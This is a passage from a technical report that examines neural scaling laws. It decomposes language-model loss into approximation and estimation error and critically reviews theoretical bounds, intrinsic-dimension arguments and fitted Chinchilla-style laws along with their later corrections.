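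At the best size, the estimation error is 2s/d times the approximation error. With s = 1 and d = 26, it is one thirteenth as large, so about 93% of the excess loss is approximation error. Doubling the model size w would reduce the approximation error by only 5% and double the estimation error, raising the excess loss by about 2%. Doubling the data at the same w would lower the excess loss by about 4%. The model is therefore estimation-limited, even though almost all of its excess loss is approximation error.

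This calculation applies to local averages, whose estimation error grows in proportion to their size. Very large neural networks can deviate from this pattern, as double descent shows.

The same balance gives a much better bound for functions with finite C_f. Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* combines an approximation error of order C_f²/w with an estimation error of order (wd/n) ln n. The best width is then of order C_f√(n/(d ln n)), and the resulting bound is of order C_f√((d/n) ln n). Apart from the logarithm, quadrupling the data halves this bound in any dimension. With a suitable target function, a developer can therefore avoid much of the increase in data and neurons that high dimension would otherwise require.

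### When the data lie on a surface

The rates above are far too slow to explain how networks learn from real data if d is the number of raw inputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs even in black and white. With s = 1, halving the squared error would take 2 to the power 25,089 times as many images, yet networks learn to classify images of this size from about 1.2 million examples.

But most of the cube of possible images is empty. The turntable photographs trace a closed curve, and a model needs answers only for the cells the curve passes through. The number of these cells grows as 1/h, regardless of the number of pixels. A smooth surface, or manifold, of dimension d passes through about h⁻ᵈ cells. The covering argument therefore applies with d as the intrinsic dimension of the data instead of the number of raw inputs.

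Several theorems show that the error falls at a rate set by the data's intrinsic dimension. *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reviews such results by Bickel and Li and by Kpotufe for older statistical methods, and by Nakada and Imaizumi and by Chen and colleagues for neural networks. The neural network results require the data to lie exactly on a low-dimensional set, which is unlikely for real data.

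Zhang and colleagues relax this condition. They allow a small fraction of the data to fall outside the set that the network fits well, and they define an effective dimension by the number of cells needed to cover the rest. In one of their examples, Gaussian data varies in every direction, but the variance shrinks exponentially from one direction to the next. The effective dimension then grows no faster than the square root of ln n. If the variance shrinks only as a power law, the effective dimension can grow as a small power of n. So the intrinsic dimension need not be constant, because a larger sample can make it worthwhile to fit finer variations. If text behaved this way, returns to scale would gradually become worse than one would predict from a single fitted exponent.

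*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) proves two theorems about transformers. Both theorems require the inputs to lie on a d-dimensional manifold and the target function to satisfy a Lipschitz-like condition, with |x − y| raised to a power β between 0 and 1. When β = 1, this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition.

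The approximation theorem constructs a transformer by dividing the manifold into overlapping patches that are nearly flat, giving each patch d coordinates, approximating the function there, and blending the results where patches overlap. For an error of ε, the number of attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions, grows as ε to the power −d/β. The number of layers needed to combine the inputs depends only on the logarithm of d, so the network grows mostly in width. Havrilla and Liao predict from this construction that the squared approximation error falls as N to the power −2β/d, where N is the size of the network.

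Their statistical theorem lets the transformer grow with the data and bounds its squared error by a multiple of

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. This is Stone's rate with d as the intrinsic dimension. The number of raw inputs appears only as a multiplier, so it does not affect the exponent.

Unlike in language modelling, the theorem assumes that the examples are independent, the labels contain no noise, and the fitted transformer has the lowest possible training loss in its class. Without noise, the bound is probably not the best available, because copying the label of the nearest example would give a smaller squared error, of order n to the power −2β/d. The theorem shows that transformers can benefit from a low intrinsic dimension, but not what exponent to expect in a language model's loss.

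### Where the exponent 4/d comes from

The best-known prediction of how loss depends on model size is Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They start from the grid of cells and assume that a network with N parameters divides the data manifold into about N regions, each with a width of order N to the power −1/d. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces, so its error within a region is of order h². The squared error is then of order h⁴:

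$$L-E\propto h^4\propto N^{-4/d}$$

The language-model loss gives the same exponent, 4/d, because its excess over E is quadratic in small errors of the predicted probabilities. This exponent is the smoothness rate 2s/d with s = 2. For d = 26, halving the excess loss would take about 91 times as many parameters.

The result for a grid of linear pieces is standard mathematics, but Sharma and Kaplan only conjecture that it extends to trained networks. A ReLU network can have many more linear pieces than parameters, but it cannot adjust them all independently, so they expect N to determine the useful number of pieces. They also assume that training finds a good arrangement of the pieces. Even then, 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent. A typical function should have an exponent close to this limit, but a function with special structure can have a larger one. For example, if a function of 26 variables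 is the sum of two functions of 13 variables each, separate parts of the network can learn them, and the exponent rises from 4/26 to 4/13. Halving the loss then takes 9.5 times as many parameters instead of 91.

To test this, they generated data with randomly initialised "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 input features, and trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate them. The measured exponents were close to 4/d. For small language models, the exponent satisfied the inequality but was well above 4/d. The teachers are generic functions by design, and the formula should work best for such functions. The experiment therefore confirms the formula in that case but reveals little about how much special structure real data have.

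Bahri and colleagues extend the argument to data and prove a weaker version of it. Suppose that the target f\* and the trained network f̃ are both Lipschitz, with constants K\* and K̃, and that they agree exactly on all n training examples. Let x′ be the training example nearest to a new point x. Since the two functions agree at x′,

$$|\tilde f(x)-f^*(x)|\le(\tilde K+K^*)\,|x-x'|$$

On a d-dimensional manifold, the average distance to the nearest of n random examples is of order n to the power −1/d. The paper's Theorem 1 uses this to show that the loss is at most of the same order, if the loss is also Lipschitz and is zero when the model and the target agree. Theorem 2 assumes unlimited data and a model with N parameters that matches the target at N random points, and obtains a bound of order N to the power −1/d.

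Both theorems assume that the network's slope K̃ stays limited as the data grow, but neither proves that training ensures this. Theorem 2 also assumes, without proof, that a model can match the target at as many points as it has parameters. Theorem 1 requires an exact fit to noise-free data, which has no direct counterpart in text because the same opening words can continue in many ways.

Bahri and colleagues expect the loss to fall faster than these bounds in typical cases, with an exponent of about 4/d, but they don't prove this for neural networks. If the model and the target function are smooth, and the loss is smooth and lowest where they agree, then the loss is at least quadratic in the distance to the nearest example. An accurate piecewise linear fit raises the power to four. With d = 26, halving the proved bound takes 67 million times as much data, while halving the expected loss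 takes 91 times as much. In experiments with teacher networks of two to nine inputs, the exponents for data closely matched 4/d, but the relation was less clear on standard image datasets.

They also work out a simpler case, a linear model built on a fixed set of random features. In this model, the number of features and the number of examples affect the loss in nearly the same way, with the same exponent. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that relies on an unproved mathematical assumption. The exponent depends on how quickly the strength of successive patterns in the data declines, which for a sufficiently smooth model is linked to d. This makes it plausible that a high intrinsic dimension slows improvement from more data as much as it slows improvement from a larger model.

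### Matching the vocabularies

Bahri and colleagues call scaling *resolution-limited* when either parameters or examples are effectively unlimited and the loss depends on how finely the other divides the manifold. If parameters are plentiful and examples are few, the number of examples limits the resolution, and improving it requires more data, not a larger model. This report classes the remaining error as estimation error, even though its exponent contains d and looks like that of approximation error.

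Their *variance-limited* regime, described earlier for small networks with abundant data, has a counterpart for wide networks with little data, in which the gap to the infinite-width loss falls as 1/w, where w is the width. They trained networks on 100 examples at widths from 64 to 11,585, and each doubling of the width halved the gap. The infinite-width loss itself was set by the 100 examples. The gap arises because the random starting weights make a finite network's predictions vary from run to run, not because the class of functions the network can represent is too small.

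Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, stress that resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling occur in the same setting rather than in separate regimes, the first for the resource that is the bottleneck and the second for the resource that is not. A developer with a fixed corpus and a very wide network could therefore see the loss fall as 1/w with added width and still be short of data. They add that random variation between networks can limit the gains from more data well before the number of examples reaches the number of parameters, so model size may still matter even when a model has more parameters than examples.

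| Term in the literature | Closest term here |
|---|---|
| Bias, in the proofs of Havrilla and Liao and of Zhang and colleagues | Approximation error |
| Variance, in the same proofs | Estimation error |
| Resolution-limited in parameters | Approximation error, falling as the model grows |
| Resolution-limited in data | Estimation error in a very large model; more data would help |
| Variance-limited in data | Estimation error in a fixed model, approaching saturation |
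| Variance-limited in width | Variation from random starting weights; not approximation error |
| Data as the bottleneck | Estimation-limited |
| Parameters as the bottleneck | Approximation-limited |

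## The argument that the limit moves to width and dimension once data are fixed

Miñoza and colleagues argue that once developers have trained on all the text there is, the limits on a model become its width and the intrinsic dimension of its data. They base this on Theorem 8.1 of their paper, a bound that adds an approximation term to an estimation term. The bound supports their conclusion about dimension, but supports the one about width only for networks that are small relative to the corpus.

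### The network in the theorem

The theorem is about a single layer of w neurons. Each neuron computes a linear function of the input x, with a weight vector W_j and a constant b_j, and the layer combines the results into

$$f(x)=\varepsilon\ln\sum_{j=1}^{w}e^{(W_j\cdot x+b_j)/\varepsilon}$$

When ε is small, this is almost exactly the largest of the w values. A larger ε blends the top few.

We can rewrite any such layer as a kind of lookup table. Pick a positive number t, and give neuron j a location y_j = 2tW_j and a stored value g_j = −b_j − |y_j|²/(4t). Completing the square then gives

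$$W_j\cdot x+b_j=\frac{|x|^2}{4t}-\left(g_j+\frac{|x-y_j|^2}{4t}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is a bowl whose lowest point is at y_j, with height g_j. The largest linear function corresponds to the lowest bowl, so |x|²/(4t) − f(x) is a smoothed minimum over w bowls. Miñoza and colleagues use this smoothed minimum as the network's prediction. At any x, the prediction comes mostly from the neuron with the best combination of a low stored value and a short distance to x.

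The same formula solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, with the stored values as the starting condition and t as the elapsed time. *Hamilton Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (Miñoza, Legara and Monterola, 2026), a web page that accompanies the paper, compares this to a spreading wavefront. The argument about data depends only on the bowls.

### The terms of the bound

Suppose that the target function is Lipschitz with constant λ, that the bowls sit on a regular grid, and that training finds the best weights for n independent examples. Up to constant factors, the theorem gives

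$$\text{excess error}\lesssim w^{-1/d}+M\sqrt{\frac{w}{n}}+\lambda^2t$$

Here M is the maximum allowed length of a weight vector. The approximation error in this bound is the average absolute distance between prediction and target, so the terms are not in nats.

The approximation term, w to the power −1/d, comes from the same grid-of-cells argument, with a bowl at the centre of each cell. The blending adds an error proportional to ε, so Miñoza and colleagues set ε to w to the power −1/d to keep this error of the same order as the approximation term.

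The bias term, λ²t, exists because every bowl has the same curvature, 1/(2t), and a minimum over bowls can't bend upwards more sharply than a single bowl does. If the target is V-shaped, with a slope of 1, and extends at least 2t to each side, any prediction of this form is off by at least t/2 somewhere, however much data there is and however many neurons the layer has.

The estimation term, M√(w/n), comes from the Rademacher complexity of the model class, which measures how closely the best function in the class can match random coin-flip labels on average. A class that can match random labels well could also fit chance patterns in a real sample. For this layer the complexity is at most of order M√(w/n), so doubling the width raises the term by 41%, and halving the term takes four times as much data.

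A smaller t reduces the bias but increases the estimation error. Since W_j = y_j/(2t), shrinking t lengthens the weight vectors, and it also raises M, which is the diameter of the input region divided by 2t. Miñoza and colleagues get their main result by holding t fixed and accepting the bias. The rest of the error then falls as n to the power −1/(d+2) at the best width, which is the square root of Stone's rate for the squared error of Lipschitz functions. If t shrinks as the network grows, so that the bias disappears too, M grows and the rate slows to n to the power −1/(d+4).

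### From the bound to a conclusion about data

If n has reached its maximum, M√(w/n) can no longer be shrunk by adding data. Miñoza and colleagues say that the bottleneck then moves to two quantities on the model's side, the width w and the intrinsic dimension d. They add that the gain from doubling n becomes negligible once n is far above w^((d+2)/d).

They prefer reducing d to increasing width, because at d = 26.3 halving the approximation term would take about 83 million times as many neurons. They suggest building symmetries into the architecture, curating the data, training specialised models for narrow domains, and routing inputs to specialised parts of a network.

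The argument assumes that:

- the bound follows the actual loss closely enough that whatever dominates one also dominates the other;
- estimation error grows with width, in proportion to √w;
- d is a property of the data that one can read off from measurements and then lower;
- n really is capped, so that neither repeated text nor text written by models counts as new samples.

All four are open to doubt. But even if we grant them all, the conclusion about width doesn't follow for every network.

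### Where widening stops helping

Start with a network of fixed width. Its estimation and approximation terms are equal when

$$n=M^2w^{(d+2)/d}$$

With far more data than this, the network is saturated. For a billion neurons and M = 1, the estimation and approximation terms are equal at 1.4 trillion samples if d = 5.7 and at only 4.8 billion if d = 26.3. A higher dimension brings saturation sooner because it makes the approximation term larger, so the estimation term matters less. Saturation is gradual. Leaving the bias aside, doubling the data lowers the bound by 15% where the terms are equal and by 2.7% at a hundred times as much data.

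This calculation holds w fixed and lets n grow. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that theories of this type offer limited insight into language models, because developers have usually increased model size and data together. It allows that they may be relevant when training data are limited. But a limit on data fixes n and leaves the developer free to choose w, so we should solve the same equation for w:

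$$w^*=\left(\frac{n}{M^2}\right)^{d/(d+2)}$$

For M = 1, n is therefore far above w to the power (d+2)/d exactly when w is far below w\*. Miñoza and colleagues' observation that more data have stopped helping thus applies to a network much narrower than the corpus could support. Widening such a network improves it. Past w\*, the estimation term is larger than the approximation term, and each added neuron increases the first by more than it reduces the second.

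In fact the bound starts to rise somewhat before w\*. Its lowest point is at

$$\left(\frac{2}{d}\right)^{2d/(d+2)}w^*$$

which is about a fifth of w\* for d = 5.7 and less than a hundredth of it for d = 26.3.

At the best width, the bound without the bias is proportional to (n/M²)^(−1/(d+2)). This doesn't depend on width, so only more data, a lower dimension or a smaller M would reduce it. A developer who runs out of new text and widens the network until the bound stops improving will therefore end up with a network that is short of data.

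The paper's rule for choosing a width has the same difficulty. It prescribes about δ⁻ᵈ neurons for a target error δ, and a network of that size needs M²δ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺²⁾ samples to bring the estimation term down to δ as well. Halving the error therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many neurons and 2ᵈ⁺² times as much data. For d = 5.7, that is 52 times as many neurons and 208 times as much data.

### An example with 300 trillion samples

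Suppose n is 3 × 10¹⁴, which would be an enormous corpus even if every token counted as an independent sample. Set M and all the constant factors to 1 and ignore the bias term for now. Miñoza and colleagues infer the two dimensions used below, 5.7 and 26.3, from published loss curves for language models, and the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about that method.

| Width | Estimation term | Sum of both terms, d = 5.7 | Sum of both terms, d = 26.3 |
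|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.457 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.422 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.400 |
| 10¹² | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.407 |
| 10¹³ | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.503 |

For d = 5.7, w\* is about 5 × 10¹⁰ neurons, and each term is 0.013 there. Doubling the corpus and adjusting the width to match would lower the sum by 9%. For d = 26.3, w\* is about 3 × 10¹³ neurons, each term is 0.31, and doubling the corpus would lower the sum by only 2%.

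A billion-neuron network with d = 5.7 fits the argument well. Doubling its width lowers the sum by 8%, compared with 2% for doubling the data, so it is approximation-limited. At ten billion neurons, doubling the width raises the sum by about 2% and doubling the data lowers it by 7%, so the network is estimation-limited, although it is still narrower than w\*.

With d = 26.3, doubling the data would lower the sum by little more than 1% at 10¹¹ neurons, and by less in narrower networks. Adding neurons also helps little when the dimension is this high, and no width brings the sum below about 0.40. The small gain from data is therefore not evidence that widening the network would help much more.

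### Why the example predicts no real model

These figures illustrate a formula and are not reliable estimates of any language model's loss. Miñoza and colleagues state that they derive their remarks on large-scale training from the bounds and make no claim about empirical performance at scale.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the error for the hardest Lipschitz target. The error could fall faster for a smoother target. The theorem's network also has one layer and evenly spaced bowls, while a language model has many layers and learns where to place its resources.

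The constants matter too. Setting M to 1 makes t half the diameter of the input region. If that diameter and λ are both 1, the bias term omitted from the example is 0.5, nearly forty times the 0.013 above. Shrinking t as the network grows removes the bias, but then the terms for d = 5.7 balance at only about 3 × 10⁸ neurons, with each term at 0.032. The choice of t, which has no obvious counterpart in an ordinary language model, therefore changes the best width by a factor of more than 100.

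The most doubtful part is the growth of estimation error with width. The slope of f is a weighted average of the weight vectors, so it never exceeds M, whether the layer has ten neurons or ten trillion. For functions of bounded slope in more than two dimensions, a standard result limits the gap between training and population error to order

$$M\,n^{-1/d}$$

at any width. In the example with d = 5.7, this is about 0.003, and √(w/n) exceeds it from about 2.5 billion neurons on. Much of the rise in the d = 5.7 column therefore comes from a loose bound, not from the network. With the tighter limit, extra width keeps helping until the approximation term has also fallen to about n to the power −1/d, which happens at roughly one neuron per sample. After that, the guarantee again depends on data and dimension. Improving the bound thus moves the point where width stops being the main limit a long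 way out, but doesn't remove it.

The paper's own experiments also suggest that √w overstates the growth of estimation error. *Hamilton Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* reports that the test error of trained networks fell as they got wider, in one, two and four dimensions. The networks learned a simple function, the distance from the origin, from 4,000 examples. With M = 1, the formula puts w\* at about 16, 63 and 252 neurons in those dimensions. The networks had up to 500 neurons in one and two dimensions and 1,000 in four, and the fitted rates were still close to w to the power −1/d. Since this is the rate of the approximation term alone, estimation error can't have been growing much. However, the paper mentions no noise in the labels, and clean labels leave less to overfit. It also reports only the best of five runs at each setting.

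Published scaling measurements disagree with the bound in another way. The bound falls with data at an exponent of 1/(d+2) when width is plentiful and well chosen, and with width at the larger exponent of 1/d when data are plentiful. Sharma and Kaplan note that measured exponents are nearly always slightly larger for data than for model size, and that this runs somewhat against the classical expectation. That expectation assumes that a larger model has a larger estimation error. In Bahri and colleagues' experiments on over-parameterised networks, the loss approached a limit as width grew, instead of starting to rise.

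### What a lower dimension would change

The argument is stronger for dimension, because d affects both the approximation term at a given width and the error that remains at the best width. In the simplified formula, about 8,700 samples with d = 5.7 would give the same error scale, 0.31, as 300 trillion samples with d = 26.3.

The theorems on data near low-dimensional surfaces also link dimension to the value of data, but dimension can be defined in more than one way. *A Statistical Analysis for Supervised Deep Learning with Exponential Families* (2024) points out that the Minkowski dimension, which measures how quickly the number of covering cells grows as the cells shrink, often overestimates the intrinsic dimension and so predicts progress that is too slow. The paper instead uses the entropic dimension, which is never larger than the Minkowski dimension and gives faster rates. A developer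 who wanted to put a value of d into the formula for w\* would first have to decide which dimension to measure.

Lowering d makes data more important. In the example, it reduces w\* from 3 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁰ neurons, so a network of a given width is more likely to be estimation-limited. Doubling the corpus then yields a gain of 9% instead of 2%. When the data have few independent directions, a modest network can resolve those directions, and the remaining error depends mainly on how well the samples cover them.

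*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind for MIST, a family of chemistry models. The loss approached its large-model limit with an exponent of about 1 as the models grew, and fell with an exponent of about 0.54 as data were added. Under the resolution-limited formula of Bahri and colleagues, the second exponent implies an intrinsic dimension of at least 7.4, which the paper considers low. It concludes that the main bottleneck has shifted to the data, probably to their quality or their coverage of chemical space. This is the opposite of a shift toward width, though the conclusion depends on having identified the scaling regimes correctly.

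How a developer lowers d also matters. If the data have a symmetry, building it into the architecture removes directions the network would otherwise have to learn, without changing the task. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so the filter has to handle only the few inputs it covers at a time.

Curation and specialisation work differently because they change the source of the data. A model trained only on mathematics may reach a low population loss on mathematics with far fewer neurons, but its loss on general text need not improve. Discarding the rest of the corpus also reduces n. This may be an excellent choice for a developer who wants a good mathematics model, but it does not lower the loss that a general model would have when the text runs out, which is the loss the argument is meant to explain.

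## Fitted scaling laws read as approximation and estimation terms

Theory alone puts the balance point of a billion-parameter model anywhere from five to 380,000 samples per parameter. To narrow this down, researchers train many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses. The best known dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues fitted

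$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens processed, and E, A, B, α and β are constants to estimate. With unlimited data, B/D^β vanishes, so A/N^α represents the approximation error. With a model of unlimited size, A/N^α vanishes, and the loss that remains above E is B/D^β, which includes both estimation and optimisation error.

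### Where the formula comes from

An appendix to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* obtains the three terms by subtracting losses, as in the four-part split above, so the decomposition is an identity that holds without any assumptions.

The powers of N and D come from results about simpler cases. Hoffmann and colleagues expect the approximation error of a two-layer network to fall as N to the power −1/2. They treat the single pass as a stochastic gradient method stopped early, and the guaranteed error of such a method can fall no faster than D to the power −1/2. They leave N out of the last term because they expect this rate to depend on the smoothness of the loss and not on the number of parameters.

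The identity does not justify leaving N out of the last term. That term is the gap between the trained model and the best model of the same size, and both change with N. Leaving N out assumes that a shortage of data raises the loss by the same amount for a model with a trillion parameters as for one with a million. It also means that doubling the model's size lowers the loss by the same amount whether the corpus is large or small, and that a larger model never does worse.

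### The fit and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the constants by minimising the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a few outliers cannot dominate the fit. The problem has no closed-form solution, so they ran a numerical optimiser from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

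They also used two methods that don't rely on the formula to estimate the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens. One traces the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of computation. The other trains models of several sizes with the same computation, fits a parabola to their losses, and takes the size at its lowest point as the best. (*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech and colleagues, 2026) traces systematic errors to the parabola when the model sizes span a wide range or are badly centred.) Both methods gave roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, but the fitted formula implied about 70.

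Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They recovered 245 of the runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and refitted the formula without five outliers that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The published data exponent, 0.28, was rounded from 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the original optimiser had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stopping also explains the original confidence intervals, which were so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

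| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The correction matters most to people who are not training compute-optimal models, such as developers with a fixed corpus. They need the formula because, as Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* points out, it gives a loss for any combination of N and D, while the other two methods apply only to compute-optimal models.

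### A trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens

The table gives each term in nats for a model with 10¹² parameters that makes one pass over 3 × 10¹³ tokens. It also shows how much doubling the parameters or the tokens would reduce the loss.

| Fit | Model term | Data term | Gain from doubling N | Gain from doubling D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.034 | 0.069 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
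| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

The fits give nearly the same model term, but their data terms differ by more than a factor of two. The model's larger error term is estimation error under the original constants but approximation error, by a small margin, under the corrected ones.

This is the same disagreement as the one about 20 and 70 tokens per parameter. Doubling N takes as much compute as doubling D, so at the compute-optimal point neither reduces the loss more. The compute-optimal ratio is therefore also the boundary between approximation-limited and estimation-limited models. For 30 trillion tokens, the boundary is at about 90 tokens per parameter in the unrounded original fit and about 15 in the corrected one. The example model has 30, between the two.

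Now suppose that the corpus grows to 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens and then stops growing, while the model can be as large as the developer likes. The loss after one pass can't go below E plus the data term:

- 1.693 + 0.031 = 1.724 nats with the unrounded original constants;
- 1.817 + 0.011 = 1.828 nats with the corrected constants.

With this corpus, a trillion-parameter model is approximation-limited under both fits, as Miñoza and colleagues would expect. Models stop being approximation-limited at about 2.2 trillion parameters under the original constants and about 22 trillion under the corrected ones. Beyond that size, the developer would gain more from doubling the text than from doubling the model.

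The corrected constants are preferable because they fit the recovered runs much better, but neither set is reliable at the example's scale. The standard error of E in the corrected fit is 0.03 nats, which is larger than the example's data term. The example also takes about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 14,000 times as many as the largest recovered run.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann found different exponents

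Two years before Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had fitted a different formula:

$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

When data are unlimited, this reduces to (N_c/N) to the power α_N, with estimated values α_N = 0.076 and N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³. When model size is unlimited, it reduces to (D_c/D) to the power α_D, with estimated values α_D = 0.095 and D_c = 5.4 × 10¹³.

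These exponents are much smaller than 0.34 and 0.28, but they describe the total loss, because Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents describe only the part of the loss above E. In the unrounded Hoffmann fit, the total loss of a 400-million-parameter model with unlimited data also falls with model size, with a local exponent of about 0.076. The missing E matters more in extrapolation. At 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens, Kaplan and colleagues' formula puts the floor for an infinitely large model at about 0.85 nats, about half of either estimate of the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend must eventually flatten, but saw no sign of it in their runs.

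The main disagreement was over how to use additional computation, C. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows as roughly C^0.5. With a hundred times the computation, a developer would need about 3.5 times as much text under the first result and ten times as much under the second, so text would run out much later if the first is right.

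Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and treated losses from partway through as final results. The learning rate is still high at that stage, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there, and short runs look less effective than they are. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

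Later work attributes much of the gap to how parameters are counted in models that small. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), by Pearce and Song, uses a formula in which embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters but only 3.5% of one with 1.5 billion. As models grow, the count without embeddings rises faster than the full count, so its apparent exponent is larger. Pearce and Song generated artificial losses from Hoffmann and colleagues' law, restricted them to the model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, and also left the embeddings out of the count. They obtained an exponent close to 0.73.

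In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues retrained the models instead. With a setup close to the original, they obtained an exponent near 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size. Counting the computation in the network's last layer lowered it to 0.70. Shortening the warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it further to 0.60. The original warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than an entire compute-optimal run for a 50-million-parameter model. The third cause they identified was that the optimiser's settings need to change with model size.

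The disagreement came more from the experiments and the accounting than from the formulas, and Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of about 0.5 has held up better. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that Hoffmann and colleagues' published parameter counts differ by up to 15% from those implied by their published architectures, but refitting the law with three different counts left the optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter each time. Other counting errors would affect the result more, since α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 when Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues added or subtracted a constant of up to 40 million parameters for every model.

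### What the 2026 refits changed

A more basic doubt is whether the law should be a sum of two separate terms. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the law to the 245 recovered runs and obtained nearly the same constants as Besiroglu and colleagues, but found that general-purpose regression methods predicted the losses better. If the sum were right, the data exponent would be the same for every model size. Fitting each size separately gave exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, averaging 0.41. Even so, the compute-optimal sizes from a neural-network fit agreed fairly well with those from the law.

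Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the shape directly. In any sum of a model term and a data term, the benefit of a larger model does not depend on the amount of data. They estimated how the benefit changed across a grid of 404 published runs and found that models gained more from added parameters when they also had more data. They therefore proposed

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

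which is Hoffmann and colleagues' law when k = 1. On the published grid and on another of 134 runs that they trained themselves, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. The additive law was accurate for typical combinations of size and data but erred at the extremes, where models had very little or very much data for their size. For three runs well outside the second grid, its average error was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new law.

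The coefficients from the second grid imply that going from 500 million to a billion parameters lowers the loss by roughly 0.15 nats with 100 billion tokens but only 0.09 nats with 10 billion. An additive law predicts the same reduction in both cases. If the interaction persists at larger scales, the additive law overestimates how much a developer with scarce text can gain by enlarging the model alone.

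The strength of the interaction varies, though. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77 and the new law predicted about as well as the old one. Videau and colleagues note that learning rate and batch size can also change the apparent interaction.

They found the irreducible loss, E, particularly hard to estimate. On their own grid of runs, the fitted E was 1.75 nats under the additive law and 1.14 nats under the coupled one. A slowly falling term and a high irreducible loss give similar curves over the range of the data, and none of their runs was large enough to distinguish them.

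Even assuming the additive formula, the data don't determine its constants precisely. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla ones, and searched for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then compared the predictions for training runs with 300 times the computation of the largest observed run. The predicted computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between equally good fits. The trillion-parameter example extrapolates much further, so its conclusion about which resource is the limit, and especially its floor at 300 trillion tokens, should count as illustrations.

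### Small models on very long runs

Saturation is easier to study than scarcity, because anyone can train a small model on far more text than it needs. The smallest model in Videau and colleagues' grid has 134 million parameters. They trained it on up to 316 billion tokens, about 2,400 per parameter, and its loss had still not levelled off.

It was nevertheless strongly approximation-limited by then. The coupled law predicts that doubling the data again would lower its loss by about 0.01 nats, while doubling its parameters would lower it by about 0.24. The additive law fitted to the same grid predicts a gain of about 0.04 nats from doubling the data. The predictions differ because, for a model of fixed size, the remaining gain from data shrinks with an exponent of 0.63 in the coupled law and 0.31 in the additive law. The coupled law predicted longer training runs more accurately, so small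 models probably saturate sooner than the additive law implies, though still far beyond 20 tokens per parameter.

Llama 3 8B, trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter, is in a similar position. If Besiroglu and colleagues' constants applied to its training data, doubling the model's size would lower its loss by 0.037 nats, while doubling its data would lower it by 0.007. Developers accept this imbalance because small models are cheaper to run.

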